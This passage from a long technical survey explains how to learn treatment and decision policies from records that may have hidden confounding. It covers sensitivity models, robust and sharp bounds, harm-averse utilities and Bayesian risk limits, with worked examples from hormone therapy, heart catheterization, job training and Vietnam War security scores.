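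The Dane County trial randomly withheld the assessment and so showed what happens without it, an advantage the Colombian study lacked. With an 80 per cent confidence band, the Colombian study's new cutoffs might not have passed either, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in results comes from the study design.

Combining data from several counties could help evaluate the matrix, but not the scoring formulas. Greiner and colleagues explain that the formulas are the same everywhere, so data from another county would not show what happens to someone with 4 points and no flag. But each county can adopt its own matrix, so people with the same scores may receive different bail recommendations in different counties. The researchers who ran the Dane County trial are running similar trials elsewhere, which could provide those comparisons.

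## What if unrecorded factors shaped past decisions?

In Dane County and Colombia, a fixed formula produced each recommendation or eligibility decision, so everything that influenced it was on file. Doctors and caseworkers often use their own judgement and may act on things they never write down. If caseworkers give training places mostly to applicants who seem motivated, the trained applicants will do better than the rest even if the training is useless. Statisticians call this hidden confounding. Most methods for learning a policy from records rule it out by assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, past treatment was as good as random. Researchers cannot confirm this assumption from the records, however many they have.

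### The case of hormone replacement therapy

Hormone replacement therapy relieves the symptoms of menopause. American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because studies of women who had chosen the therapy suggested that it protected the heart. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 analysis pooled these studies and found that women who took oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the usual risk of coronary heart disease. Kallus and Zhou cite a 40 to 50 per cent reduction in risk from the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme.

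The same programme randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the combined therapy or a placebo. Heart disease was 1.29 times as common with the therapy (95 per cent interval 1.02 to 1.63). The organisers stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, and prescriptions later fell by 80 per cent. A hospital that had learned a treatment rule from the observational records could have harmed the patients it expected to help.

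One explanation is that women who took hormones were already healthier. *Getting It Right* describes them as leaner, better educated, less likely to smoke, and more likely to exercise and seek medical care. Analysts can adjust for smoking if it was recorded, but they can hardly adjust for a general tendency to look after oneself. Hidden confounding may not be the full explanation, though. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* notes that many of the studies compared periods on and off the therapy, whereas the trial compared women who started it with women who did not. A method that allows only for hidden confounding would not correct that mismatch.

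### A limit on hidden influence

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how strongly hidden factors could have affected past decisions. Let e be the recorded probability that people with certain features received treatment, and e₀ the true probability for one of them once the hidden factors are also taken into account. The model assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [ e₀ / (1 − e₀) ] / [ e / (1 − e) ] ≤ Γ

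so hidden factors can multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. At Γ = 1 they have no influence, and as Γ grows without limit the model stops restricting anything.

Suppose the recorded probability is 0.5, which means odds of 1. With Γ = 1.5, the true odds lie between 0.67 and 1.5, so the true probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The inverse weight, one over that probability, lies between 1.67 and 2.5 instead of exactly 2. The range is wider for rare treatments. At a recorded probability of 0.1, the same Γ allows weights from 7 to 14.5.

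Even Γ = 1.5 can reverse a conclusion. Suppose caseworkers trained half of a group of similar applicants, and 60 per cent of the trained applicants found work, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If training costs 0.10 per person, training everyone appears to gain 0.10 per person over training no one. But perhaps half the group are motivated and find work with or without training, while the other half never do. If caseworkers trained motivated applicants with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4, the records would look the same. Training would then have no effect, and the agency would lose 0.10 per person by training everyone.

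The worst-case gain reaches zero at Γ = 1.25. The agency can therefore be confident of not losing only if hidden factors moved a 50 per cent chance of training to somewhere between about 44 and 56 per cent.

### Minimising the worst-case loss

Kallus and Zhou use this model to choose a policy. Their outcomes Y are losses, and the records contain several possible actions t. The method has four steps:

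1. Estimate the recorded probability of each action from people's features, and let w be one over the probability of the action each person received.
2. Allow that person's weight W to be anything from 1 + (w − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(w − 1).
3. For each candidate policy π, find the permitted weights that make its estimated loss against the baseline π₀ as large as possible.
4. Choose the policy for which this largest loss is smallest.

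For a given set of weights, the estimated loss against the baseline is

R̂(π; W) = Σₜ { Σᵢ [ π(t | Xᵢ) − π₀(t | Xᵢ) ] Yᵢ Wᵢ / Σᵢ Wᵢ }

where the sums over i cover the people who received action t. This is the quantity that Kallus and Zhou call regret. Step 3 is easy to compute. For each action, the worst weights take their highest values for records that count most against the new policy and their lowest values for the rest, so the computer only has to find where to switch.

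#### The improvement theorem

Write R̄(π̂) for the worst-case estimate of the chosen policy. If the true weights are among the permitted ones, then with two actions and probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss against the baseline is at most

R̄(π̂) + [ (BK + 3) / ν ] × √( 2 log(20/δ) / n )

Here B is the largest possible size of an outcome, K depends on the complexity of the policy class, and ν is a lower limit on the true probability of every action. As with maximin gain, R̄(π̂) cannot be positive if the policy class includes the baseline. Any harm is then at most the second term, which shrinks as records accumulate. If R̄(π̂) is negative enough to outweigh that term, the new policy is an improvement.

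The theorem's bound is loose in moderate samples. With 10,000 records, B = 1, ν = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the second term is at least 0.26 even if K is zero. The theorem also requires overlap, so it does not apply to a fixed cutoff.

#### Why the baseline matters

Hidden confounding makes the baseline's value uncertain too. The values of the baseline and the new policy depend on the same unknown weights, and the worst-case weights depend on where the two policies differ, so changing the baseline can change which policy ranks best.

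In the job-training example with Γ = 1.5, training everyone could lose 0.10 or gain 0.23 per person compared with training no one. An agency that now trains no one would therefore keep its rule. So would one that now trains everyone, because stopping could lose 0.23 per person. The neighbouring districts in the earlier example also keep their own rules.

### Tests on simulated and medical data

Kallus and Zhou first simulated 50 datasets of 200 people with five recorded features. They let treatment depend on whether it would help the person, and set the odds of treatment at the limits allowed by Γ = 1.5. The baseline was to treat no one. Two standard methods that assume no hidden confounding produced worse policies than the robust method.

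They then returned to hormone therapy. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 women in the randomised trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus a bonus for women on the therapy that represented its other benefits. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 points let them study treatments that ranged from mostly harmful to mostly helpful. These are the results for a bonus of 0.93, again with a baseline of treating no one:

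| Γ used to learn the policy | Estimated gain in the trial, in points |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | −0.24 |
| 1.13 | −0.08 |
| 1.15 | 0.21 |
| 1.20 | 0.47 |
| 1.25 | 0.13 |
| 1.35 | −0.08 |

The standard methods did harm at this bonus, and so did the robust method when Γ was too low. The robust method helped only within a narrow range. When the therapy was worth little, the robust method mostly avoided the harm that standard methods did but could not improve on treating no one. When the therapy was worth a lot, a standard method did better because the robust method's caution left too many women untreated.

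A higher Γ was not always safer in these tests. With a bonus of 1.43, the policy gained 0.21 points at Γ = 1.15 but lost 0.51 at Γ = 1.28. Some of this difference is probably noise. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 17 points, the difference between two groups of 6,800 women has a standard error of about 0.3. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular value of Γ.

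### Sharper bounds

A bound is sharp if no narrower one is valid under the same data and assumptions. In *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, Dorn and Guo (2021) show that earlier bounds based on weights are too wide even with unlimited data, because they allow weights that are inconsistent with the recorded data.

In the job-training example, the older method makes training look as good as possible at Γ = 1.5 by giving a weight of 2.5 to trained applicants who found work and 1.67 to those who did not. These weights average 2.17, but the true weights must average 2 because caseworkers trained exactly half the group. Requiring the weights to average 2 lowers the largest possible gain from 0.28 to 0.23.

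The same requirement applies separately to each kind of case. In an example by Dorn and Guo, a coin toss decides treatment whatever the value of a recorded feature, and outcomes rise with that feature. The records show a one-half chance of treatment for people with high values and for people with low values, but the older method still allows for the possibility that the chances were two-thirds and one-third, respectively. If the feature has a standard deviation of 3 and other variation in outcomes has a standard deviation of 1, the older bounds are more than three times as wide as the sharp ones.

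Dorn and Guo prove that one such requirement per bound is enough, although there seem to be infinitely many. For the lower bound on an average outcome, the worst case gives the highest weight to the lowest 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes within each kind of case, and the lowest weight to the rest. At Γ = 1.5 and a recorded probability of 0.5, 40 per cent of records get a weight of 2.5 and 60 per cent get 1.67, so the average weight is 2.

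#### A more stable estimator

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* turns these bounds into a method for choosing policies. Kallus and Zhou's method finds a single switching point for each action across all the records, so an error in a few estimated probabilities can change many weights. The newer method calculates a bound for each kind of case and action, then corrects for the main effect of errors in the estimated probabilities and outcomes. The resulting estimator is efficient, meaning that in large samples it has the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have.

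The next table shows average gains over a random policy in simulations, where both robust methods knew the true Γ.

| True Γ | Standard weighting | Standard doubly robust | Kallus and Zhou | Efficient and sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The new method is clearly better when confounding is strong, but at Γ = 2 it has the smallest gain of the four. At Γ = 8, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.89 when the recorded probability is 0.5, which would be extreme in many applications.

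The paper also uses a randomised stroke trial with four treatment options. To create confounding, the researchers deleted 60 per cent of the untreated patients with high blood pressure and 60 per cent of the aspirin patients with low blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. The new method found the best policy overall and performed best at Γ = 24. But deletions of this size change the odds of a treatment by a factor of about 4 at most, so the best-performing Γ was not a good measure of the actual confounding.

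#### Worst-case value is not worst-case gain

The main version of this method maximises a policy's worst-case value, not its worst-case gain over the baseline. These two aims lead to different choices in the job-training example, although the paper describes them as equivalent. At Γ = 1.5, the worst-case value is 0.40 for training everyone and 0.33 for training no one. The method would therefore select training everyone, even though this could do worse than a baseline of training no one by 0.10 per person.

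The paper also gives a bound for comparing a new policy with a baseline. The bound combines the worst case for the new policy with the best case for the baseline, even for people whom both would treat alike, so a policy could appear worse even when compared with itself. The bound is valid but more pessimistic than the data require, which would make it harder for an agency to show an improvement.

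*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* derives sharp formulas for worst-case value and worst-case gain, and its method works with standard decision-tree software. In an application to job training, a standard method assigns training to nearly everyone, while the robust method increasingly selects people with more education and lower past earnings as Γ rises.

In a second application, to the Head Start preschool programme, the standard method enrols no children, while the robust method gives priority to children from poorer families whose mothers have less education. This result could not come from guarding against a loss relative to enrolling no one, because if the estimated gain from enrolling a group is negative before allowing for hidden factors, its worst case is negative too. The robust method must therefore be using a different baseline or comparing worst-case values.

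### Choosing Γ

Analysts cannot determine Γ from the data, because it describes the influence of unrecorded factors. A common approach, which Jesse Hsu and Dylan Small proposed in 2013, is to leave out one recorded feature at a time, re-estimate the probability of treatment, and see how much the odds change. People who know the setting can then judge whether an unrecorded factor could matter as much as, say, age.

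In the hormone data, Kallus and Zhou found that, for most features, leaving one out multiplied the odds by between 0.8 and 1.2. The model limits changes in both directions, so a multiplier of 0.8 corresponds to Γ = 1/0.8 = 1.25. Age had a stronger influence, so a hidden factor as important as age would need a higher Γ, and the records can't rule out such a factor.

Kallus and Zhou also suggest learning a policy at each of several values of Γ and calculating its worst-case loss at all the others. In the hormone data, a policy learned at Γ = 1.05 could do substantial harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. One learned at 1.14 appeared safe up to 1.2 and gave up little if confounding was weaker. But in the trial results for a bonus of 0.93, there was a loss at 1.13 and a gain at 1.15, so choosing 1.14 leaves almost no margin.

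If Γ is too low, the true weights may lie outside the permitted range, and the improvement theorem no longer applies. If Γ is too high, Kallus and Zhou's method tends to return to the baseline. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning* reports this pattern in simulations with a true Γ of 7, where its own method still beat a standard one with Γ set as high as 100. That comparison was with a random policy, so it does not show that the newer method would be safe for an agency whose current rule is better than random.

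Analysts who think hidden factors mattered only in exceptional cases can also limit the average change in the weights. This makes the method less cautious without lowering the limit for any individual, but it adds another number that analysts cannot estimate from the data.

As with the limit on how fast success changes, the training agency can report the value of Γ at which its decision changes, here 1.25. It can then ask caseworkers whether anything they noticed but did not record could have had that much influence.

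Sometimes part of the treatment process was random. In the job-training study, a lottery decided who was eligible, but people could decline. Such a lottery is called an instrument because it affects who receives training, is unrelated to hidden factors, and affects outcomes only through training. The instrument can be used to calculate separate bounds on the effect of training. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* chooses the smallest Γ that gives a lower bound no higher than the lower bound from the instrument.

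### When individual decisions do worse

Bounds from an instrument need no Γ, but they can be very wide. Wide bounds can mislead, as in Cui's earlier example, where a rule treats only one of two groups although treatment helps both. In the first group, a coin toss raises the chance of treatment from 50 to 90 per cent. About 27 per cent of treated people succeed, compared with 7 per cent of untreated people.

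When the coin favours treatment, 10 per cent of people still go untreated, and nobody knows how they would have done if treated, so the success rate if everyone were treated could be anywhere from 24 to 34 per cent. When the coin does not favour treatment, half the people receive it anyway, so the success rate without treatment could be anywhere from 3 to 53 per cent. Subtracting the second range from the first gives the earlier range for the effect, −0.29 to 0.31.

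Without a lottery, the minimax-regret choice is based on the midpoint, which is equivalent to assuming that half of unseen outcomes are successes. That is much higher than any success rate in the data. In the second group, people are slightly more likely to receive treatment, so more of the outcomes without treatment are unseen. The assumption therefore favors withholding treatment, just enough to move the midpoint below zero.

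Cui calls this paradox "1+1<2". The example has no hidden confounding, so a standard analysis leads to the correct decision, which is to treat both groups. Pooling the groups and using the instrument's bounds leads to the same decision. Only an analyst who both allows for hidden confounding and decides separately for each group makes the mistake. Under maximin gain, an agency that currently treats no one would treat neither group, which is safe but forgoes a gain of 0.20 per person.

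Cui concludes that analysts may need to adjust for a feature without basing decisions on it. Cui also concludes that they can start with a standard analysis and change its recommendations only where the instrument's bounds contradict them.

In the data on 3,010 young American men, living near a college serves as the instrument for education. A standard analysis, which assumes no hidden confounding, recommends more education for 2,106 of the men and not for the other 904. The bounds reverse the recommendation for only 53 men, 45 of them towards more education. For most of the others, the bounds are too wide to settle the question, so the recommendation still relies on that assumption.

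## Can a rule that is safe on average still harm people?

Suppose a hospital runs an ideal randomised trial, so large that sampling error is negligible. In the trial, 70 per cent of patients survive with a new treatment and 60 per cent survive without it. Treating everyone is safe in the sense used so far, because it raises average survival by 10 percentage points. But the treatment may kill some patients who would have survived without it, and nobody can tell from the trial how many.

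### How many losses an average can hide

Every patient belongs to one of four types, whose shares are a, r, h and d:

| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive treated | Survives either way (a) | Rescued (r) |
| Would die treated | Harmed (h) | Dies either way (d) |

The hospital learns from the trial that a + r = 0.70 and a + h = 0.60. Subtracting gives r − h = 0.10, so the hospital knows how many more patients the treatment rescues than harms, but not how many it rescues or how many it harms.

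It can still bound the share harmed. These patients would all survive untreated, so they make up at most 60 per cent of the total. They would all die if treated, so they also make up at most 30 per cent. In general, if m₁ is the survival rate with treatment and m₀ the rate without it,

max(0, m₀ − m₁) ≤ h ≤ min(m₀, 1 − m₁)

These are called Fréchet bounds, and here the share of patients harmed lies between 0 and 30 per cent. Both ends are possible, since the treatment could rescue 10 per cent of patients and harm nobody, or rescue 40 per cent and kill 30 per cent. The same formula gave the range of 0 to 40 per cent in the earlier job-training example.

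Recorded features can narrow the range, as Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows. Suppose half the patients are severe cases and half are mild:

| Cases | Survival treated | Survival untreated | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Mild | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| All, from the two groups | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.20 |

Treatment lowers survival among mild cases by 10 points, so it harms at least 10 per cent of them. The hospital can now conclude that treating everyone would kill at least 5 per cent of its patients, which it could not conclude from the pooled figures. The range shrinks to a single number only if, within each kind of case, one of the two actions has a certain outcome.

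Kallus applies the bounds to a French experiment with three kinds of help for unemployed people: standard benefits, publicly run counselling and privately run counselling. On average, slightly more people found work within six months with public counselling than with private, so a policymaker might switch from private to public, especially if it also saved money. The lower bound on the share of people harmed by this switch is zero without personal features, but when these are included, both the bound and its lower confidence limit are above zero. Some people would therefore have found work with private counselling but not with public. The same holds for moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. We cannot tell from the analysis who these people are, although it is sensible to look for them in groups with a negative estimated effect.

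### Counting a harm for more than a rescue

An ordinary utility, like those used so far, gives the same score to a treated patient who would have died anyway and to one whom the treatment killed. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, let the utility depend on both potential outcomes. Treating a patient gains u_g if it rescues them, loses u_l if it harms them, and costs c in every case. Since r = h + m₁ − m₀, the gain from treating everyone instead of no one is

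u_g r − u_l h − c = u_g (m₁ − m₀) − (u_l − u_g) h − c

If harms and rescues have equal weight, the gain doesn't depend on the unknown h, so the trial is enough to determine it. If a harm counts twice as much as a rescue and treatment costs nothing, the gain is 0.10 − h. It could be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.10, and a larger trial would not narrow that range.

Koch and Imai (2025) show in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that, given overlap and no hidden confounding, data can rank every pair of rules by a utility only if that utility is additive, meaning that each part that depends on the decision involves just one potential outcome. Weighting harm and rescue unequally breaks this condition, because whether a treatment harms someone depends on their outcomes both with and without it. With only two actions, every additive utility also ranks rules as some ordinary utility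 would. A hospital deciding whether to treat therefore cannot give harm extra weight without relying on something the data do not reveal, unless it can assume that the treatment harms nobody.

More kinds of penalty are possible when there are three or more actions, but data can identify the average of only some of them. Suppose a judge can release an arrestee, order supervision or detain them. A penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released depends only on the outcome under release, so data can identify its average. A penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented depends on the outcomes under both release and supervision, so data can only bound its average.

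### How the comparison changes the rule

Given a range for h, Ben-Michael and colleagues choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a comparison policy. They consider never treating, always treating, and the oracle policy, which someone would follow if they knew h for each kind of patient. The table gives the result when a harm counts twice. Its last column shows how high survival with treatment must be for the rule to treat, if 60 per cent survive without it.

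| Comparison | Worst loss if everyone is treated | Worst loss if no one is treated | Choice | Survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never treating | 0.20 | 0 | Treat no one | 80% |
| Oracle | 0.20 | 0.10 | Treat no one | 73% |
| Always treating | 0 | 0.10 | Treat everyone | 60% |

Maximin gain means comparing a new rule with the hospital's present practice, which is never treating if the hospital does not yet use the treatment and always treating if it already treats everyone. Both hospitals would keep their present practice, as the two training districts did.

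How much the weight on harm matters also depends on which policy the hospital uses as its baseline. If the baseline is never treating, the hospital treats only if a harm counts at most 1.33 times as much as a rescue. The limit is 1.67 if the baseline is the oracle. There is no limit if the baseline is always treating, because the treatment might harm nobody, in which case stopping it would lead to more deaths.

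These rules treat either all patients of a given kind or none of them. If treatment could be assigned by lottery, the minimax-regret rule would treat a random third of the patients, which lowers the worst-case regret from 0.10 to 0.067. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave randomized rules to future work.

If a rescue counts for more than a harm, the pattern reverses. The rule that guards against losses relative to never treating becomes the ordinary rule, which treats wherever average survival rises by enough to cover the cost. The rule that guards against losses relative to always treating now treats some groups even though treatment lowers their average survival.

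#### Learning the rule from a finite sample

The bounds depend on survival rates that analysts have to estimate. They also take different forms depending on whether m₀ + m₁ is above or below 1, so analysts must sort patients by an estimate of that sum. Ben-Michael and colleagues limit how far the learned rule's worst-case loss can exceed the smallest worst-case loss in the policy class. When the comparison is never or always treating, the limit has three parts:

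1. Overfitting, which grows with the complexity of the policy class and shrinks as records accumulate.
2. The error in the estimated chances of treatment multiplied by the error in the estimated outcomes, so that accuracy in one makes up for inaccuracy in the other.
3. Mistakes in sorting patients, which matter little for patients whose sum is close to 1.

Comparing with the oracle adds more sorting errors, because the analyst must also estimate who benefits on average and what the other minimax rules would do.

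This result implies a kind of safety guarantee. If the policy class includes never treating, the best rule's worst-case loss relative to never treating is at most zero, so the learned rule's loss is no larger than the limit. But the limit is loose: with 5,735 records, a confidence level of 95 per cent, and at least a 10 per cent chance of either action for every patient, sampling variation alone contributes about 4.4 times a constant that depends on the utilities, before any allowance for complexity.

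The guarantee also concerns the worst case rather than the true regret against the oracle. In simulations with up to 10,000 records, true regret kept falling as records were added if harms and rescues had equal weight, but levelled off if the weights were unequal, because the people who would be harmed cannot be identified just by adding records.

### Who should have a heart catheter?

In right heart catheterization, doctors thread a tube into the pulmonary artery to diagnose a patient's condition. The findings can lead to life-saving treatment, but the procedure is invasive. Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalyse a controversial 1996 study of 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. They estimate that it raised 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Doctors chose whom to catheterize, so this estimate is valid only if there was no hidden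 confounding.

The simplest rules use only a patient's predicted chance of being alive after two months and the presence or absence of a do-not-resuscitate order. They assign catheterization to patients whose predicted chance is below a cutoff, which can differ between patients with and without the order. A rescue always has a weight of 1, and the weight on a harm varies from 0.5 to 2.

With equal weights, the cutoff is 50 per cent for patients without an order, and no one with an order has the procedure. When harm has the larger weight, the analysts compare rules with never catheterizing. As the weight on harm rises, the cutoff falls until nobody has the procedure. When harm has the smaller weight, they compare rules with always catheterizing. The rule then covers almost all patients without an order and most of those with one, although the procedure raises their mortality on average.

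Part of this swing comes from changing the comparison at equal weights. A hospital that compared every rule with never catheterizing would keep the ordinary rule for any weight on harm below 1. When rules are compared with the oracle at every weight, they change less. Even at a weight of 0.5, nobody with a do-not-resuscitate order has the procedure.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also learn small decision trees from ten clinical variables. For each tree, they bound the share of patients who would have a harmful procedure and the share who would miss a useful one.

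| Rule | Harmful procedures, at most | Missed useful procedures, at most | Expected mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catheterize almost no one | Almost none | 25% | In between |
| Equal weights | 6% | Just over 18% | Lowest |
| Catheterize almost everyone | 30% | Almost none | Highest |

By these estimates, more patients die under the strongly harm-averse rule, which almost never uses the catheter, than under the rule with equal weights. But the harm-averse rule lowers the maximum number of deaths that the procedure itself could cause.

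### Outcomes with more than two levels

When outcomes are ordered levels, such as no, partial and full recovery, a utility for every pair of potential outcomes would need 9 values for three levels and 25 for five. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* avoids this by asking only whether treatment would leave a person strictly better off. Let η be the share of whom this is true. If Y(1) and Y(0) are the levels with and without treatment, then

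η is at least the largest value, over levels j, of Pr(Y(1) ≥ j) − Pr(Y(0) ≥ j)

η is at most 1 minus the largest value, over levels j, of Pr(Y(0) ≥ j) − Pr(Y(1) > j)

Suppose 50 per cent of treated patients recover fully, 30 per cent partly and 20 per cent not at all. Among untreated patients the figures are 30, 40 and 30 per cent. At least 20 per cent of patients must do better with treatment, because full recovery is 20 percentage points more common with it. At most 70 per cent can do better, because the other 30 per cent recover fully without it.

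If treating someone who benefits gains 1 and treating anyone else loses l, treatment is worthwhile when η exceeds l / (1 + l). As with other ranges, minimax regret without a lottery uses the midpoint, here 0.45, so the hospital would treat these patients as long as l is below about 0.82.

Grouping people this way makes the problem manageable but fits "do no harm" poorly, because it counts people unaffected by treatment the same as people harmed by it. In the survival example, treatment rescues between 10 and 40 per cent of patients, so the midpoint is 25 per cent. With l = 1 the threshold is 50 per cent, so the hospital would treat nobody, even though the treatment may harm no one.

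Standard corrections for estimation error fail because these bounds contain a maximum and a minimum. The paper's main technical step is to replace both with smooth approximations and then apply a correction. In simulations, nearly all of the improvement came from the correction rather than the smoothing. With 5,000 records and accurate estimates of the outcome and treatment probabilities, an uncorrected method did as well or better.

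One application uses data on 8,319 employed Americans with retirement accounts to study who would report better health if they held the account through their main employer. Raising the loss l from about 0.33 to 0.43 cuts the share assigned to such an account from roughly 80 to 50 per cent. People in good health may be more likely to find jobs that offer these accounts, so the result is more useful as a warning that the assignments are sensitive to l than as advice on pensions.

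### Harm to groups that the data can identify

Nobody can tell which individuals a treatment would harm, but the data may show that a recognisable group does worse on average with it, as the mild cases did. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) groups people who have the same recorded features and defines a rule's average conditional risk as the share of the population in groups that do worse under the rule than under the status quo.

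In one example, the population has two equal groups. The first new rule raises the outcome by 4 for group A and lowers it by 2 for group B, while the second raises it by 1 for both. Both rules have an average gain of 1, so both satisfy the same guarantee about the average. The average conditional risk is 50 per cent for the first rule, because it hurts group B, which is half the population, and zero for the second.

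Individuals can still be harmed when the average conditional risk is zero. If the hospital had recorded no features, treating everyone would score zero, although up to 30 per cent of patients might die from the treatment. The measure depends on which features the analyst includes, and recording whether a case is severe or mild raises it to 50 per cent.

#### Limiting the risk

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible effects, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Jia and colleagues choose the rule with the highest expected value under the posterior, subject to a limit ε on its expected average conditional risk. The calculation has three steps:

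1. Fit a Bayesian model to the records and draw many possible versions of the effects from the posterior.
2. For each kind of case and each possible change of decision, calculate the average gain across the draws and the share of draws in which the change does harm.
3. Choose the rule with the largest total gain whose average probability of harm, over the whole population, is at most ε.

Maximin methods have to search over outcome functions and policies together. This approach instead fits the model first and then searches for a policy, which makes it practical to combine flexible models with complicated rules.

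Suppose the status quo treats nobody, and there are two equally large groups. The posterior mean of the treatment effect is 10 in the first group, with a variance of 100, and 1 in the second, with a variance of 0.1. Without a limit on the probability of harm, the best rule treats both groups. The probability of harm is about 16 per cent in the first group and less than 0.1 per cent in the second, so treating both gives an average of 8 per cent. If ε limits this average to 5 per cent, the rule treats only the second group. The expected gain per person across the population then falls from 5.5 to 0.5.

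That is a lot to give up, and it happens because the limit depends on how likely a loss is, not how large it would be. The limit also applies only to the average across the population, so with ε at 5 per cent, a rule could be certain to harm a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population, provided it risks no harm to anyone else. An agency that wants to protect every group would have to limit the probability of harm in each one separately.

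#### Simulations

Jia and colleagues test the method on simulated samples of 50 to 500 people, in which treatment helps only the quarter with positive values of two features. When the data come from a randomised experiment, a looser limit leads to rules that harm more of the groups, until they harm as many as rules chosen with no limit. In small or noisy samples, a limit of about 5 per cent also gives a higher average value than no limit, because it stops the method from changing decisions on weak evidence.

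When the data come from a deterministic rule, the results depend on the prior. A prior under which effects vary smoothly lets the analyst extrapolate further from the observed cases, and in the simulations this increased the share of people in harmed groups. If the prior is wrong, the true share of people in harmed groups can exceed the limit even when the posterior probability of harm is within it.

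### Security scores in the Vietnam War

From 1969, the American military used a revised version of the Hamlet Evaluation System to score the security of regions in South Vietnam from 1 to 5. The system turned 169 indicators into 20 scores, such as enemy military activity and public health, and combined these in three stages using fixed tables. Air force commanders consulted the final score when they chose targets, and gave higher priority to regions with lower scores. Dell and Querubin compared regions just above and just below the thresholds, and concluded in 2018 that the air strikes were largely counterproductive, increasing insurgent activity and reducing civic engagement.

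Jia and colleagues ask whether the military could have improved the tables with data available at the time. They use scores from the last quarter of 1969, when commanders targeted 1,024 of 1,954 regions, and measures of safety, the economy and civic society from January 1970. They keep the structure of the system and require that a better input never lowers the final score.

They first change only the last table, which combines the military, political and socioeconomic scores. The new table gives the military score less influence and mostly rates regions as more secure than the original did, which would probably have meant fewer air strikes. A looser risk limit leads to more changes and a higher expected value. When they let all the tables change, with a 10 per cent risk limit, socioeconomic scores gain influence for all three outcomes. Political scores gain influence when the aim is civic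 society and generally lose it when the aim is the economy.

Every region's score followed from a formula, so these conclusions depend on extrapolation. The prior is weak. It gives about 90 per cent probability to effects that change by no more than 11 log-odds units per unit of distance between regions, and a change that large can take a probability from below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. Under a maximin rule that allowed for such steep changes, hardly any departure from the status quo could count as safe. The Bayesian method still recommends departures because it averages over possible functions and gives unlikely ones little weight. Its results were broadly similar under smoother and rougher priors.

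The improvement is also only a prediction from the model, since no one ever used the new tables. The utility includes only regional outcomes, not whatever military purpose the strikes had. Commanders also weighed other information, and might have responded differently to scores they knew were more lenient.

### Does "do no harm" justify extra weight?

Ben-Michael and colleagues motivate unequal weights with the Hippocratic principle and with the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between killing one person and letting five die. Many doctors feel more responsible for a patient killed by a drug than for one who died without it. Such a preference can be rational. Koch and Imai report that preferences based on counterfactual outcomes can satisfy a generalised version of the standard axioms of expected utility, including transitivity. Harm can also have consequences that aren't recorded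 in the outcome. Kallus mentions effects on people's later behaviour and on an organisation's reputation. For example, patients may avoid a hospital whose treatments kill people.

The strongest argument against giving harm extra weight is that doing so can override what every patient would choose. Patients don't know their type before treatment, so each faces a 70 per cent chance of survival with treatment and 60 per cent without it. Anyone who cares only about surviving would accept. A hospital that counts harm twice and uses never treating as its baseline would not offer the treatment, and 10 more patients in every hundred would die than if it treated everyone.

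The extra weight also applies to the share of people harmed, which nobody can observe. Koch and Imai cite work by Philip Dawid, and by Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, on this difficulty. In the survival example, the hospital withholds treatment because it might harm 30 per cent of patients, although the data fit equally well with it harming none.

Which action counts as doing harm also depends on current practice. If the hospital already treats everyone, stopping would kill the patients whom treatment rescues, between 10 and 40 per cent of the total. Counting those deaths twice makes withdrawal look worse than the 10-point fall in survival alone would suggest. The principle can therefore be used to defend whichever practice is in place.

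These objections are strongest when the outcome covers what people care about and they can decide for themselves. A patient who fears being killed by a treatment more than dying of the disease can take that into account when deciding whether to accept the treatment. People cannot refuse a bail rule or a benefit cutoff that applies to them, so officials have more reason to give weight to harm on their behalf.

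Limits on harm to identifiable groups are easier to defend. Patients with mild cases can see from the trial that treatment would lower their chance of survival from 95 to 85 per cent, and would object in advance. If doctors can distinguish mild from severe cases in time, protecting these patients doesn't require giving extra weight to harm, because treating only severe cases raises the overall gain from 10 to 15 percentage points. If they can't, the hospital has to weigh a 30-point gain for half its patients against a 10-point loss for the other half.

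## What changes when decisions follow one another?

Many institutions make repeated decisions about the same person. A caseworker may see a jobseeker every month, and what she does in March affects whether he has a job in April. A new rule therefore changes the decisions and, through them, the situations that come up later.

### A jobseeker as a Markov decision process

The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each state and action. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

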